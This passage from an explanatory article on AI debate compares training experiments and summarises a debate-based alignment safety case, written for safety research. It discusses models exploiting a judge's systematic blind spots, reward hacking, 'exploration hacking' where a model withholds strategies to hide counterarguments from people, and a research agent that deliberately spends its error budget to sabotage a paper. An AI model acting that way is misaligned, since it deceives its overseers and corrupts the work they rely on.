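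One of the published examples shows a danger in picking critiques by their effect on the judge. The problem was to find how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network, and the proposed solution used a wrong formula. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. One critic also calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge remained 59% confident in the solution. Another critic calculated 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment counts this as a successful counterexample, but the correct number is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The judge rejected a wrong formula because of a wrong calculation, and the same critique could presumably have led it to reject a correct formula.

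The three experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

| | DeepMind | Concurrent experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | Competition mathematics, with room to improve | Easier mathematics that the starting model had nearly mastered | 28 questions that the model usually failed |
| How the solver improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning, with reasoning cut to 768 tokens | Selection among drafts, without training |
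| Critic | Trained, with a word limit | Trained | Prompted, with or without selection |
| Result | Accuracy held up and hacking slowed | Accuracy rose and hacking worsened | A critic helped, but selecting its best critiques did not |

The DeepMind team thinks its results differ from the concurrent experiment's largely because the two started with different models. If a model can already solve most of the problems and recognise most errors, the critic has little left to learn except persuasion. This is plausible, but the experiments also used different rules, and nobody has varied the models and the rules separately.

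The findings on critics conflict more sharply. In the DeepMind team's preliminary trials, a fixed critic, meaning one that did not learn, worked no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from a fixed critic. The two findings could both be right if a fixed critic works until the solver learns how to get past it, which takes many rounds of training. Selecting among 50 drafts can't reveal this, because the solver doesn't learn from one question to the next. If so, a fixed critic would be adequate for choosing between existing answers but not for a long training run.

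### From a training run to a safety argument

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to establish to argue that a system trained this way was safe to use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, an AI agent does research inside an AI company, and the main worry is that it might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a sealed data centre and sends out a paper at the end of each run. The argument has four main claims.

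| Claim | What it requires of the judge |
|---|---|
| 1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game nearly as well as possible. | Nothing directly |
| 2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. | Limited systematic error |
| 3. The error rate stays within a set limit during use, because debate training continues. | The same, since the judge still supplies the reward |
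| 4. The system cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors. | Nothing further, but the limit on errors must be right |

Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to "wash out over the course of training", so they worry only about systematic ones. If a judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability *e*, a correct answer earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*. The difference is

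**1 − 2*e***

which favours the truth whenever *e* is below one half. A judge who errs at random 20% of the time therefore still rewards honesty, although training takes longer. Now take a judge who is wrong in only 1% of ordinary cases but always accepts a certain kind of false argument. That argument earns 1, while a correct answer earns 0.99 or less, so training favours the false argument. The second judge looks far better in a test on ordinary cases and is far worse to train against.

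If the judge has such a blind spot, a system that plays better will exploit it more reliably, so skill at the game is not reassuring by itself. The DeepMind experiment gives some evidence on the first two claims. When the team matched versions of Alice and Bob from different stages of training, their results against each other changed little after about 40% of the run, so they may have been close to the best play they could learn. But with that judge and no word limit, the game clearly did not reward correctness.

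A model might also hold back in training by avoiding strategies that would earn a high reward, such as making a counterargument it aims to hide from people, so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and consider the lack of any reliable way to rule it out a major gap. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have begun to study it by trying to create models that persistently underperform on some debate topics but not others.

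The fourth claim uses the error rate to limit how much damage the agent can do. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and would need 50 bad ones to sabotage a paper. An error rate of 0.1% allows about 10 bad actions, which is too few, but a rate of 1% allows about 100. The sketch assumes the worst case, in which the agent uses these errors deliberately, and calls for resetting the data centre after each run so that they can't accumulate. It also requires the finished paper to pass several separate debates. Like a majority vote, this guards against random mistakes but not against a blind spot that all the debates share.

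The sketch is based on the prover-estimator protocol. Guan and Hou (2026), who made the first attempt to train language models with that protocol, report in *When Debate Fails* that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training can find. But their model had only about a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed even to state a valid probability. It may have been too weak to play, so the result is stronger evidence that the theorem doesn't guarantee successful training than that the protocol cannot work.

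Buhl and colleagues do not think developers can make a strong safety argument from the sketch with current techniques, and they expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to ensure. An AI model would have to stand in for human judges, because training needs far more verdicts than people can give. A developer would then have to show that people make few systematic errors and that the model imitating them adds few of its own. Trial debates on mathematics could measure the human errors, but the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. Nobody yet knows how low the rate of systematic error would have to be.
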